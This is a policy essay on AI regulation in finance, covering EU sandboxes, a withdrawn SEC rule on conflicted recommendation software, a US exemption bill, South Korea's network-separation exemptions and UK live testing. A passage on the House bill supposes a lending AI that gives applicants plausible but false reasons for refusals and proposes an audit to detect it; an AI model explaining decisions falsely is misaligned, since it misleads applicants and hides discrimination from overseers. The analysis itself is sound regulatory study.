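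The claim that the law came too early is convincing for the timetable, which depended on standards that nobody had written, but less so for credit scoring. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and regulators understand the danger of discrimination much better than the dangers of general-purpose models.

The EU could have split the duties instead of delaying them all. A bank does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI, or to write down who might suffer if the model is wrong. If those duties had started in August 2026, the Commission would have had two years of rights assessments to study before its 2028 report.

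### Sandboxes with protection from fines

Under the old timetable, the national AI sandboxes and the high-risk duties would have started on the same day. Firms will now have at least four months to use a sandbox before the duties apply, and longer in countries that open one early.

A bank that joins a sandbox agrees a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its model, possibly on real applicants. At the end it gets a report on what it did and learned, which supervisors must view favourably when they later check whether the model complies. If the bank follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. It is protected from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part and gave guidance.

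This protection is useful because a bank that finds a gap like the one between groups A and B would otherwise have little reason to show it to an official who might fine it. The risk is that an authority gives poor advice and then cannot punish the result. Victims can still sue, however, and the authority can stop a test that proves dangerous.

Lenders mostly cannot use another benefit of the sandboxes, the reuse of personal data collected for a different purpose. Article 59 allows this only for sandbox projects that serve the public interest in listed fields such as health, energy and transport, and private lending is not one of them.

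Ahern doubts that enough firms will want to join a sandbox. They may worry about confidentiality, and the authority cannot relax the rules for them as some financial regulators can. Completing a sandbox also doesn't create a presumption that the product complies, whereas following an official standard does. A bank can certify its own scoring model without using a sandbox. For now, the lack of standards may make sandboxes more attractive than Ahern expected, because an authority's guidance is one of the few ways to find out what compliance requires.

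Ahern also questions whether authorities can cope with running sandboxes. The same officials may have to advise firms, supervise them and enforce the law against them, and the Act requires authorities to keep up with demand for sandbox places. If national authorities interpret the Act differently in their sandboxes, firms may choose the most generous sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". She wants the Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate, to issue common rules.

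The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to set common rules for governing sandboxes. It also allows the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, but only for systems the AI Office supervises, which excludes most banks' scoring models.

In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) divide the sandbox process into 29 activities, from first advice to monitoring after a firm exits, and derive 15 requirements for the technical testing environment. In what they call a core sandbox, officials mainly explain the law. An extended sandbox adds structured tests of accuracy, bias, robustness and security, for which the authority would need technical experts. They also write that authorities may grant temporary exemptions from some duties, such as record-keeping. This conflicts with Ahern's account, and the Act's text is closer to hers because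 the Act removes fines rather than duties.

In a core sandbox, the bank would learn that its credit-scoring model is high-risk and how to document it. Only an extended sandbox could reveal the gap between groups A and B.

Even then, the bank would not know which of the people it refused would have repaid, a problem the table above does not show. A sandbox could fill this gap by having the bank lend small amounts to a random sample of people in the high-risk band. If the bank sampled 200 people from each group and the model is right, about 80 in each would default. A much higher repayment rate in group B would show that the model overestimates that group's risk. The bank would lose money on the test and wait a year or more for results, so few banks would do this unprompted.

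Such a test would also answer an objection from Sofia Ranchordás, who argued in 2021 that governments often design regulatory experiments, including those with AI, too poorly to support general conclusions. Without a comparison group, an AI sandbox would be as weak a basis for revising the law as the FCA's sandbox.

Spain has gone further than most countries. It created a sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act was final, and selected 12 high-risk AI systems for it in 2025. In December 2025 its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides developed through the sandbox, on subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight. These could help banks that are still waiting for official standards. But they only explain how to comply, and are not evidence that compliance makes banks treat applicants more fairly.

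## Two US proposals for AI in finance: a rule on conflicts and a bill for exemptions

The EU has delayed its duties for AI in lending but kept them. In the United States, the SEC proposed new duties for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software, then abandoned them in June 2025. The following month, members of Congress introduced a bill that would instead let financial firms ask for exemptions from existing rules while they test AI. Neither proposal has taken effect, so the evidence comes from their design and from similar schemes elsewhere.

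### Software that favours the broker

Brokerage apps can record what customers read and which prompts they act on. A model trained on this data can learn what will make a particular customer buy, and the SEC worried that firms would use such models for their own benefit. Many American brokers charge no commission on share trades. Instead, they often earn money from trading companies that pay to receive their customers' orders, so they gain when customers trade more, even if the customers don't benefit.

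As an invented example, suppose an adviser's app chooses between two funds by giving each a score:

score = yearly value to the customer + w × yearly revenue for the firm

Fund A is worth $50 to the customer and earns the firm $5. Fund B is worth $40 to the customer and earns the firm $20. If w is 0, the app recommends A. If w is 1, it recommends B by 60 to 55, and the customer loses $10 a year while the firm gains $15. The recommendation switches from A to B once w exceeds two-thirds.

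The SEC proposed its rule on 26 July 2023, by three votes to two. The firm would have had to look for any conflict of interest, meaning any case where the software took the firm's own interest into account, which in the example is any w above 0. It would then have had to decide whether the conflict put its interest ahead of the customer's, which happens here only when w is above two-thirds. If so, it would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect, not just tell customers about the conflict. Setting w to 0 would eliminate the effect, and using revenue only to choose between funds that are equally good for the customer would neutralise it.

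The conflict is harder to find when nobody has explicitly programmed the software to favour the firm. A model trained to maximise the number of trades might learn to send alarming news to nervous customers. The proposal therefore required firms to test their software before using it and periodically afterwards. One possible test would be to compare the model's prompts to customers with those of a version trained only to improve customers' returns.

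### Objections to the SEC's rule

The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour or investment results, if the firm used it in dealing with investors. The definition was not limited to AI. It left out tools that only inform, such as a page showing an account balance, but it could include a spreadsheet that forecasts a customer's retirement savings. Firms would have had to examine many ordinary tools that posed little danger, which was the critics' best point. In 2024 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended a narrower scope.

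Critics also called the evidence thin. Evidence did suggest that an app's design affects how people trade. In a 2022 experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, people on a simulated trading platform who received points for trading made 39 per cent more trades than a comparison group, though the points were worth almost nothing. But the experiment did not measure how often real firms steer customers towards choices that profit the firm, or how much customers lose as a result. The SEC argued mainly from firms' incentives and acknowledged that it could not quantify many of the rule's benefits.

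The third complaint was that the law already dealt with the problem. Since 2020, brokers have had to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend an investment, and advisers owe their clients a broader duty of loyalty. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over an automated adviser that kept part of each client's money in cash. The cash earned income for Schwab's bank, and the SEC found that Schwab had misled clients about the cost.

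Both sides can use the Schwab case, which shows that automated advice can favour the firm and that the SEC could punish this without a new rule. But the charges concerned misleading statements, so a firm that described the same arrangement honestly might have been able to keep it. And the duty on brokers applies only to recommendations, which may not include a notification that a share is "trending". Defenders of the proposal could add that disclosure works poorly for a model that treats every customer differently and changes each month, because no short notice could describe what it does.

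Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had also warned that firms' reliance on the same few models could cause a crash, but his proposal did not address that risk.

### What a narrower rule would have changed

On 12 June 2025 the SEC, by then under Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It said it did not intend to adopt final rules on them and would issue a new proposal if it later decided to act. It made no finding about whether the harm existed.

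The SEC could have answered the complaint about breadth by covering only software that learns from the behaviour of ordinary investors and prompts them to trade. This narrower rule would also have been easier to defend in court. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's new rules for private fund advisers, partly because one provision the SEC relied on protects only retail customers. The AI proposal relied partly on the same provision, and it too covered investors in private funds.

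An expiry date would have helped less, because the SEC usually gives firms many months to comply with a new rule. Even a rule adopted in early 2024 might have produced little evidence before the SEC's leadership changed.

The SEC could have learned more by asking for evidence first. For example, it could have required large brokers to test their apps and report how often the software put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, and postponed the duty to fix the problem. That would have been cheaper for firms, and the results would have helped show whether the existing duties were enough. The SEC could still collect much of this evidence without a new rule, because its examiners can already inspect brokers' records.

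### How a firm would get an exemption

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that existing rules and fear of enforcement discourage useful experiments. French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced it with support from both parties in both chambers, according to the committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

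The 2025 text would require seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), to create an "AI Innovation Lab" or give the job to an existing office. Any firm regulated by one of these agencies could apply, alone or with other firms, to test a financial product that makes substantial use of AI. The bill excludes insurance. An AI developer that none of the agencies regulates could apply only with a regulated partner.

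As another invented example, suppose an online lender overseen by the CFPB wants an AI system to explain its loan refusals in conversation. An act of Congress requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and a CFPB regulation sets out the details. The lender wants to replace the usual written notice. Its application would have to:

1. name the regulation that it wants the CFPB to waive or modify;
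2. propose another way to comply, and explain why this is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks;
3. explain how the test would serve the public, for example by improving access to credit, and how it would improve something such as efficiency, competition or risk management;
4. explain why the test would not endanger the financial system or national security, or undermine the rules on money laundering;
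5. propose an end date and limits on the test's size and growth, and supply a business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

The first two items make up what the bill calls an alternative compliance strategy. If the lender shows that its application "more likely than not" meets the requirements, the CFPB must approve it. The CFPB has 120 days to decide and can extend this by another 120. If it has not decided after 240 days, the application takes effect automatically.

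If the CFPB refuses, it must give written reasons, and it cannot take enforcement action over the proposed test for 30 days. If it approves, it can enforce the waived regulation only in the way the strategy sets out, although it can still act against fraud and unsafe practices. It can ask a federal court for an injunction to stop a test if it finds an immediate danger to consumers or investors, or a risk to financial markets, deposit insurance funds, national security or the fight against money laundering.

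Each test would run for at least a year, and the agencies would have to create a procedure for extensions. The bill sets no maximum length, whereas Utah's relief agreements last at most two years.

Each agency would send Congress a first report within two years of enactment and another in each of the following seven years. The reports would give combined findings and lessons, without naming firms or including confidential business information.

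### The bill in 2026

The House committee voted 33 to 19 for an amended bill, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. It sent the new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), to the full House on 24 June. On 22 July, Senate Republicans added a similar section to the Clarity Act, a large bill on digital assets. Under the Senate version, firms could apply starting one year after enactment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The SEC is not on the note's list of agencies that would need a lab, but the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* would create a separate "Micro-Innovation Sandbox" run by the SEC and the derivatives regulator.

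In August a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the AI section (PYMNTS, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act*, 2026). Both chambers were still considering the plan at the time.

The most detailed criticism comes from Woodall (2026), in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a brief for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. It compares the House and Senate versions, and the Senate's is weaker on several points:

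| Subject | House committee's version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| The CFPB's role in tests by banks | Same oversight as the other agencies | None |
| Customers' privacy | Agencies may write rules if they think it appropriate | No provision |
| Orders to stop a test without going to court | Allowed if the test is causing "unmitigable or irreparable" harm | No provision |
| Risk assessment, testing and monitoring | Firms must describe whatever applies to their test | No such requirement |

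Woodall objects to the approval standard in both versions but does not mention automatic approval, so legislators may have dropped that part of the 2025 text.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, is much broader. It would let companies in any industry apply through the White House science office for relief from federal regulations that affect their AI products. The relief would last two years at a time, up to ten years in all.

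### Would the tests reveal anything?

The best argument for the bill is that some rules assume a human employee or a paper form, and a firm that finds a better method may have no lawful way to try it. A regulator may quietly decide not to enforce such a rule, but the firm can't rely on that decision and the public has no record of it. The bill would require an application, an end date and reports to Congress. The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents fintech companies and banks, supports it alongside other bills on assessing the risks of AI.

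Consumer Reports accepts that innovation can increase competition and benefit customers, but it opposes the bill because firms could seek waivers from consumer protection law while testing AI on their customers. Woodall adds that firms would not have to tell customers about the AI or let them opt out, and that the public would have no chance to comment on an application.

His most important objection is that the bill does not require continuing tests or audits. In the lender's case, the danger is that the AI gives applicants a plausible but false reason, such as a short credit history when the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode. Applicants could not tell that the reason was false, so their complaints would reveal almost nothing about the problem.

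The lender could detect false explanations with a small audit. It could take 100 refusals, change the factor that the AI gave as the reason for each, and check whether the scoring model's result improved. If 5 per cent of the explanations were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The lender would need to repeat the audit whenever it or its supplier changed a model.

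The low standard for approval makes good testing more important. In the earlier invented example, with payoffs of 10 and minus 50 and a 20 per cent probability of harm, a one-tenth trial beat a ban if q, its chance of revealing the harm, exceeded 22 per cent. An agency that must approve whatever is "more likely than not" safe could have to accept a probability of harm of 49 per cent. The value of the trial would then be:

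0.1 × (0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 50) + 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 50 × (1 − q) = 24.5q − 21.34

The trial would now beat a ban only if q were above 87 per cent. An audited test of the lender's explanations could reach that level, but a test for system-wide harm almost certainly could not.

Woodall goes too far in arguing that companies would choose their own regulation. The 2025 text lets an agency attach any further conditions, so the CFPB could require monthly audits and end the test if more than 2 per cent of explanations were false. Firms could ask for relief only from regulations, not from acts of Congress, so the lender would still have to give truthful reasons. But much of the practical protection is in the regulations, and agencies would not have to set strict conditions. Woodall distrusts the agencies' current heads, whom he considers too close to the industry. Congress could avoid relying on them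 if the law required the audit, limited the number of customers and included a power to suspend a test immediately.

### Allen's case against AI sandboxes

Allen thinks regulators should decide whether to have a sandbox at all before considering such repairs. She accepts that good design can reduce some of the dangers. But in her view, regulators give up known protections for benefits that ten years of fintech sandboxes have not demonstrated, and they should not repeat this with AI. She mainly criticizes schemes that relax rules, so her argument applies more to the House bill than to the FCA's sandbox, which mostly keeps rules in place.

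Allen doubts that the products are worth the risk. She argues that many fintech companies offer little beyond a pleasant app, and that some profit by avoiding rules their competitors follow. On AI, she cites a 2024 study in which specialised legal research tools gave false information in at least a sixth of their answers, and a case in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer misled by its chatbot. She adds that much of the saving disappears if a person has to check everything the software produces. AI has improved so much since then that these examples are a poor guide to its current abilities. Some products from the FCA's sandbox also had measurable benefits, such as cheaper transfers to South Africa.

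Her argument that AI does not need the help has held up better. Investors put enormous sums into AI and fintech in the United States without much help from sandboxes. Allen cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who think loosening rules makes most sense in industries with little innovation. Banks already use AI in lending, trading and customer service under existing law. The best reply is that a rule can block particular products even when total investment is high. But a firm whose product is blocked should be able to name the rule and show why the product cannot comply, which is more than the bill requires.

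Allen also argues that a sandbox attracts companies that want relief, so regulators learn nothing from those that designed their products to comply or those that claim the law does not apply to them. This is a serious problem if the regulator wants to know how firms will behave under a looser rule, but it matters less if the regulator wants to learn about the technology. An AI model that invents reasons for loan refusals at one lender may well do so at others that rent the same model, however honest the first lender is.

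Agencies may also fail to share what they learn with each other. Allen suggests that regulators who want "their" firms to succeed will hesitate to share bad news, and she notes that before the 2008 crisis, agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across the financial system. Her evidence from sandboxes is weaker. An international network of regulators tried to run joint tests from 2020, and only two of 38 applicants reached live testing. But the firms had to satisfy different rules in each country, which is enough to explain the result even if no regulator withheld information.

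The House bill would require agencies to share some information. A firm with several regulators would have to notify all of them within five business days of applying. The annual reports to Congress would be less useful, because an agency with only three tests could say very little about them without identifying the firms. Congress could require agencies to share full results with one another in confidence and to publish what went wrong in each test.

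Sandboxes are also expensive. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations, written with researchers at Cambridge, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report also found that regulators could answer most of firms' questions without a live test, often through an advice office. Arizona's sandbox had attracted only 14 firms by early 2025. A few tests can still justify the cost if they improve a rule for thousands of firms, but a regulator should try the advice office first. A shortage of resources would be especially dangerous under the 2025 text of the House bill. An agency with too few staff to assess an application in 240 days would approve it by default, and would probably also have too few to supervise the test.

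The conditions that favour regulatory capture are the most worrying part of Allen's case. Officials who rely on a company to explain its technology may come to see the risks as the company does, and officials who chose the company have a reason to want it to succeed. Advice offices, which Allen prefers, create some of the same closeness, but if a firm fails, the officials who advised it do not have to defend a decision to exempt it.

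Allen's best evidence comes from Canada, where the law professor Douglas Sarro studied how provincial regulators treated cryptocurrency trading platforms in their sandboxes. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one from ordinary securities markets or had already harmed customers enough to attract public attention. When the platforms' time in the sandbox ended, they still could not comply with the law. The regulators could either enforce the law, which would in practice have closed the platforms, or make the exemptions permanent. They made the exemptions permanent, which left other firms to compete under stricter rules.

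This is the Collingridge dilemma in a sandbox, because each platform had gained customers and staff by the time its exemption was due to end. The House bill could lead to the same result, since it lets agencies extend a test without setting a final date. Congress could instead set a maximum term, after which the agency would have to either change the rule for every firm or apply the old rule to the exempted firm. Allen prefers that regulators change rules for a whole industry, and a maximum term would at least lead to such a change after a successful test.

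## South Korea's temporary exemptions for generative AI in finance

South Korea already does much of what the House bill proposes. Its Financial Services Commission (FSC) can exempt a firm from a rule while the firm tests a new service, and since November 2024 it has used this power to let banks and insurers connect to generative AI. The rule it relaxes protects against hackers, so a mistake could expose customers who never use the new service.

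### Keeping banks off the internet

On 20 March 2013, malware disabled computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and some banks had to suspend services. Since September 2013, financial firms have had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, according to The Korea Times (2024). *금융사도 생성형 AI를 활용할 수 있도록, 망분리 규제가 완화될 예정입니다* (2024), a note by the law firm 법무법인 세종, traces this network separation rule to the March attack.

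The rule is meant to keep malware from reaching a bank's internal systems if an employee opens an infected attachment on a computer with internet access. It has two main parts, one for the computers staff use for internal work and one for the servers that process data. Neither can do much to protect a public website, because customers must be able to reach it.

Most generative AI runs on its supplier's computers, and users reach it through the internet, so this rule kept it out of banks' internal systems. The rule also blocked ordinary office programs that suppliers run in the cloud and rent out, known as software as a service (SaaS).

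### How a firm gets an exemption

The legal basis for the exemptions is the Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, which took effect in April 2019. A firm applies to have its product designated an "innovative financial service" and lists the rules that would prevent it from offering the product. A review committee considers whether the product is new, whether consumers would benefit, whether the firm needs the exemption and how it would protect customers. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) then decides whether to grant the designation.

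A designation lasts up to two years, and the FSC can extend it once for up to two more. If the firm asks for a permanent rule change and the government agrees, the exemption can continue for up to another 18 months while officials amend the law. The House bill sets no such final date.

For generative AI, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects firms, and the Financial Security Institute (FSI), the sector's security body, also check each applicant's defences and advise on them. The review covers the intended use, the range of data and the security standards, according to the lawyers Choi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Fintech 2026*. The FSC may also require particular terms in the firm's contract with an overseas AI supplier.

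### The 2024 plan and the first ten services

In August 2024 the FSC (2024) published a plan to relax network separation in stages. Firms would first use generative AI and more kinds of cloud software through the sandbox. If that went well, firms could then handle personal credit data without first replacing names and other identifiers with codes, a step called pseudonymisation. In the long run, the FSC wanted to replace detailed security rules with broad principles and make firms pay compensation and penalties when their security failed.

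Within weeks, 74 firms had applied for 141 exemptions. On 27 November 2024 the FSC designated the first ten generative AI services, from nine firms, as reported in Asia Economy's *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI*. The firms included Shinhan Bank, KakaoBank and Kyobo Life, and the services included conversational help with currency exchange and the analysis of insurance coverage.

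Coverage analysis shows what the exemption makes possible. Suppose a customer has three policies and wants to know whether they would pay for a long hospital stay. The insurer's system would have to:

1. collect the terms of the three policies and replace the customer's identifiers with a code;
2. send the terms and the question over the internet to the supplier's AI model;
3. match the answer to the customer and display it.

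The insurer needs the exemption for the second step because the separation rule forbids it. A security review can check that the connection leads only to the approved supplier and that no names get through. It would not catch an answer to a customer that wrongly lists an excluded treatment as covered. Testing the answers could find such errors quite cheaply, because an insurance expert can compare each answer with the policy.

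### Many designations, fewer services

The number of exemptions across all kinds of financial innovation has grown quickly. Jo's *Designation of Four Innovative Financial Services* reports 106 designations by May 2020. Four years later the total was 323, according to *'클라우드 기반 소프트웨어 서비스(SaaS)의 내부망 이용' 혁신금융서비스 신규 지정* (2024), a release by the FSC (금융위원회). By 28 January 2026 it had reached 1,035. The FSC granted more than twice as many in those 20 months as in the previous five years.

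Far fewer products have reached customers or staff. A report by the industry group Startup Alliance, summarised in VentureSquare's *Startup Alliance publishes report analyzing 1,035 innovative financial services* (2026), found that firms had launched 39 per cent of the 1,035 designated services. Financial institutions held 79 per cent of the designations and start-ups 10 per cent. The launch rate was lower for generative AI. Of the 169 services the FSC had designated by 15 April 2026, 45 (27 per cent) had opened, according to Asia Economy's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated* (2026).

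One cause of delay was that a firm had to go through designation again even for a minor change of AI model, so the exemption itself had a pacing problem. Since April 2026, firms have first submitted a written form, which the FSI uses to rate the change's effect on security. If the effect is minor, the firm can launch at once. If it is moderate, the firm proposes extra safeguards and waits for the FSI to assess them. Only a change with a significant effect has to go through designation again.

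This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the rating covers only security. A new version might be as secure as the old one but much worse at reading insurance policies.

### The first exemption to become a rule

Office software was the first use to leave the sandbox. In January 2026 the FSC proposed a permanent exemption for SaaS and gave the public 20 days to comment. The FSC's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) reports that 32 firms had received permission to run 85 programs since September 2023, which the FSC took as proof of stability. But these figures measure how widely firms used the software. The number of attempted attacks, leaks and failed inspections would have been better evidence of its safety.

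The FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) lists fairly strict conditions for the permanent exemption, which took effect on 20 April 2026. The FSI must screen each program in advance, and firms must secure the devices that connect to it. Every six months, firms must also assess their own compliance and report to their chief information security officer.

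The exemption does not cover software that handles customers' identification or credit data. The trade group BSA had argued in *Korea* (2026) for the secure use of SaaS with such data and for less prescriptive controls. The law firm Kim & Chang notes in *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용* that the exemption also excludes servers and that the controls are much the same as in the sandbox. The main change is that financial firms now check their own compliance instead of first submitting their plans for review.

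| Use | Status in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Office software on staff computers | Permanent exemption | No customer identification or credit data, even pseudonymised |
| Cloud software on servers, or with pseudonymised customer data | Temporary designation | Approval case by case |
| Generative AI for services and internal work | Temporary designation | Approval case by case |
| AI that looks for security weaknesses | One-year promise of no enforcement | Selected firms only |

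### AI as a reason to relax the rule

The debate changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Hackers with such a model could find weaknesses faster than banks could repair them, but the separation rule, which was meant to keep hackers out, prevented banks from using similar models to defend their own systems.

The FSC responded in May with a faster kind of exemption, described in its *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). Selected firms would get a no-action letter, like those in the FCA's sandbox, covering breaches of the separation rule for one year. They could use AI and cloud software only for security, and would have to report what they learned so that the FSC could write guidance for the whole sector. The 49 eligible firms each had at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff.

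Ten firms, including Shinhan, Hana and Woori banks, received no-action letters in June. The letter (금융감독원, *비조치의견서*) lets them connect servers directly to outside AI, which the permanent exemption for office software does not allow. By September the authorities had confirmed that AI could search large amounts of source code for weaknesses within hours, according to 임's *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'* (2026).

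This test had a much better chance of producing useful evidence than most sandbox tests. A bank can confirm a reported flaw by trying to exploit it, and a flaw that one bank finds in widely used software probably exists at other banks. The duty to report findings also helps firms beyond the ten in the test.

However, few firms wanted to take part. Park Min-kyu, a member of parliament, told a hearing in October that only 20 of the 49 had applied. *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026) reports that Park blamed the one-year limit, which had no provision for an extension and gave firms little time to recover the cost of building a system. The EU's pilot for securities markets had a similar problem, even with six-year permissions.

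### The hacks of autumn 2026

Hackers broke into a series of financial firms from late September. By 5 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents, and the authorities had confirmed that about 473,000 records were leaked, according to 도 (2026), *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준*. Some payment and cryptocurrency firms lost money they managed. The authorities had found no direct losses to individual customers but feared that fraudsters would use the stolen data.

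Two of the ten firms in the security test were among the victims. 박 and 조 (2026) report in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* that Shinhan lost the data of about 25,000 customers and Hana that of 89, while Woori detected an attack but no leak. On 4 October the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, called for defences that used AI against AI. Two days later the FSC postponed choosing a second group of firms.

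Both sides cited the hacks to support their position. Many attackers got in through neglected systems at the edges of a firm's network. Supporters of separation argued that firms should secure these systems, such as websites for loan brokers, first. Some observers credited separation with protecting the most important financial data. A senior official replied that the rule had little direct connection to the leaks and that banks needed AI to prepare for more advanced attacks.

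The official was probably right about the cause, since separation was never meant to protect websites that outsiders must reach. The leaks are therefore equally weak evidence against relaxing the rule and for considering it obsolete. If separation did stop hackers from moving further inside, that would be hard to see in the leak figures.

At least two of the ten firms in the test suffered leaks (20 per cent), compared with 37 of the roughly 580 firms under inspection (about 6 per cent). These rates are not directly comparable, because large banks attract more attacks and run more websites. It would be fairer to compare the ten with firms that applied for the first group and did not get in, much as Cornelli and colleagues compared firms in the FCA's sandbox with later entrants. The FSC has more qualified applicants than places, so it could make the comparison fairer still by choosing at random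 among those that meet its security standard.

The delay lasted about a month. In early November the FSC admitted NongHyup and IBK but left out KB Kookmin, one of the country's largest banks, according to 서 (2026), *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정*. Someone in the industry guessed that Kookmin would be admitted later.

The hacks did lead to stricter rules in other areas. The FSC ordered a check of every external connection at the 580 firms and proposed that large firms test for weaknesses twice a year instead of once. Every firm would also have to find and list all its computer systems (류, 2026, *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*). A bank is unlikely to protect a website it has forgotten, so this requirement may prevent more leaks of the kind that occurred than either keeping or dropping network separation.

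### Should the exemptions become the rule?

The FSC argues that separation slows a change that other industries are making quickly, and that a few capable firms should be exempted from it first. Fairness is also a good argument for a permanent rule, which gives every firm that meets the conditions the same rights, while case-by-case approval favours firms with lawyers and security staff. A permanent rule also goes through public comment, unlike a single designation. Startup Alliance wants the authorities to publish clear criteria for turning an exemption into a rule, so that firms with good results know what to expect.

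The worry is that hundreds of exemptions can repeal a safeguard without anyone deciding to repeal it. Each review asks whether one firm's connection is safe enough, and the answer can be yes every time while the total risk becomes unacceptable. As an invented example, suppose each exempted AI service has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting hackers into a bank, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in is:

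1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36 per cent with the 45 services that had opened by April 2026

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁹ ≈ 82 per cent if all 169 opened

In practice the risks are not independent, because a break-in at one shared AI supplier could expose many banks at once.

The office software exemption mostly avoids this criticism. The FSC announced in 2024 that it might make such exemptions permanent, consulted on the text and excluded the most sensitive data and the servers. The criticism applies more to the FSC's later plans. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the FSC announced it would widen the exceptions and lift separation altogether for firms with advanced security. The FSC also plans to test AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, with common standards for proving an agent's identity and the limits of its authority. Hackers who took over such an agent could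 move money as well as steal records.

The FSC also promised to supervise new risks, including the danger that AI systems all act alike. Like the FCA, it could count how many firms depend on each supplier, which should be easier because firms have to report when they change models. Before it frees any firm entirely from network separation, it could also publish how often exempted firms were hacked compared with similar firms that still followed the rule.

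## UK live testing of AI and the dispute over "wait and see"

The UK has no financial rules written specifically for AI. Its regulators apply their existing rules to it, and the FCA runs schemes in which it helps firms test AI. In January 2026 a committee of MPs called this a wait-and-see approach and said it could lead to serious harm.

### Relying on existing rules

British financial regulators have resisted calls for an AI rulebook, according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a December 2025 note by the law firm BCLP. The FCA had recently told MPs that it would continue to focus on outcomes and treat all technologies alike.

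The FCA relies mainly on two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty, an outcomes-based regulation in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes offering products that meet their needs at a fair price and helping them understand what they are buying. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the executive in charge of the relevant part for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

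Suppose a bank offers an AI agent that moves customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank should be able to show that customers understand what they have authorised and that the fee is fair for what they gain. If the agent locks up money that customers need for emergencies, a named executive may have to explain why nobody prevented it. These duties already apply and continue to apply when the bank replaces the model, whereas the EU's duties for AI in credit scoring start in December 2027.

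The drawback is that firms cannot easily tell how much checking is enough. If the agent makes 10,000 transfers a day, it is unclear whether an executive who has staff review 50 of them has taken reasonable steps. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that this uncertainty slows decisions because managers fear being punished personally. One firm thought people expected AI to be nearly perfect even when it already did better than a human.

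Firms disagree about what further guidance the FCA should give. TheCityUK, an industry group, asked in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI* for clarity on how the rules apply to particular uses, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some of its members wanted the FCA to publish non-binding worked examples. Others wanted more guidance only where there was evidence of a problem, perhaps because examples can come to be treated as rules.

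### Two schemes for testing AI

The FCA's AI Lab runs a scheme for each stage of development. The Supercharged Sandbox is for early experiments. It gives firms powerful computers, datasets and AI tools, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). A start-up with no customers yet might use it to test whether a model can recognise fraudulent payments.

AI Live Testing is for systems that are ready for real customers. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and received 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Many firms said they had built working prototypes but never launched them, because they were unsure about the rules or lacked the necessary skills.

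The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and said it might admit more, depending on how varied and representative the proposed uses were. Applications for the first cohort closed on 15 September 2025, and the FCA planned to start work with those firms in October. This first cohort included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, so large banks were better represented than among the early users of the FCA's original sandbox. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that firms were testing AI for financial advice, resolving debts, handling complaints and helping customers spend more wisely. The second cohort could apply from 19 January to 24 March 2026, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025).

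Participants work with the FCA's regulatory and technical staff, and with Advai, a British AI-testing company. One method they explore is "output-driven validation", which means judging a system by its results. This can be useful when nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers.

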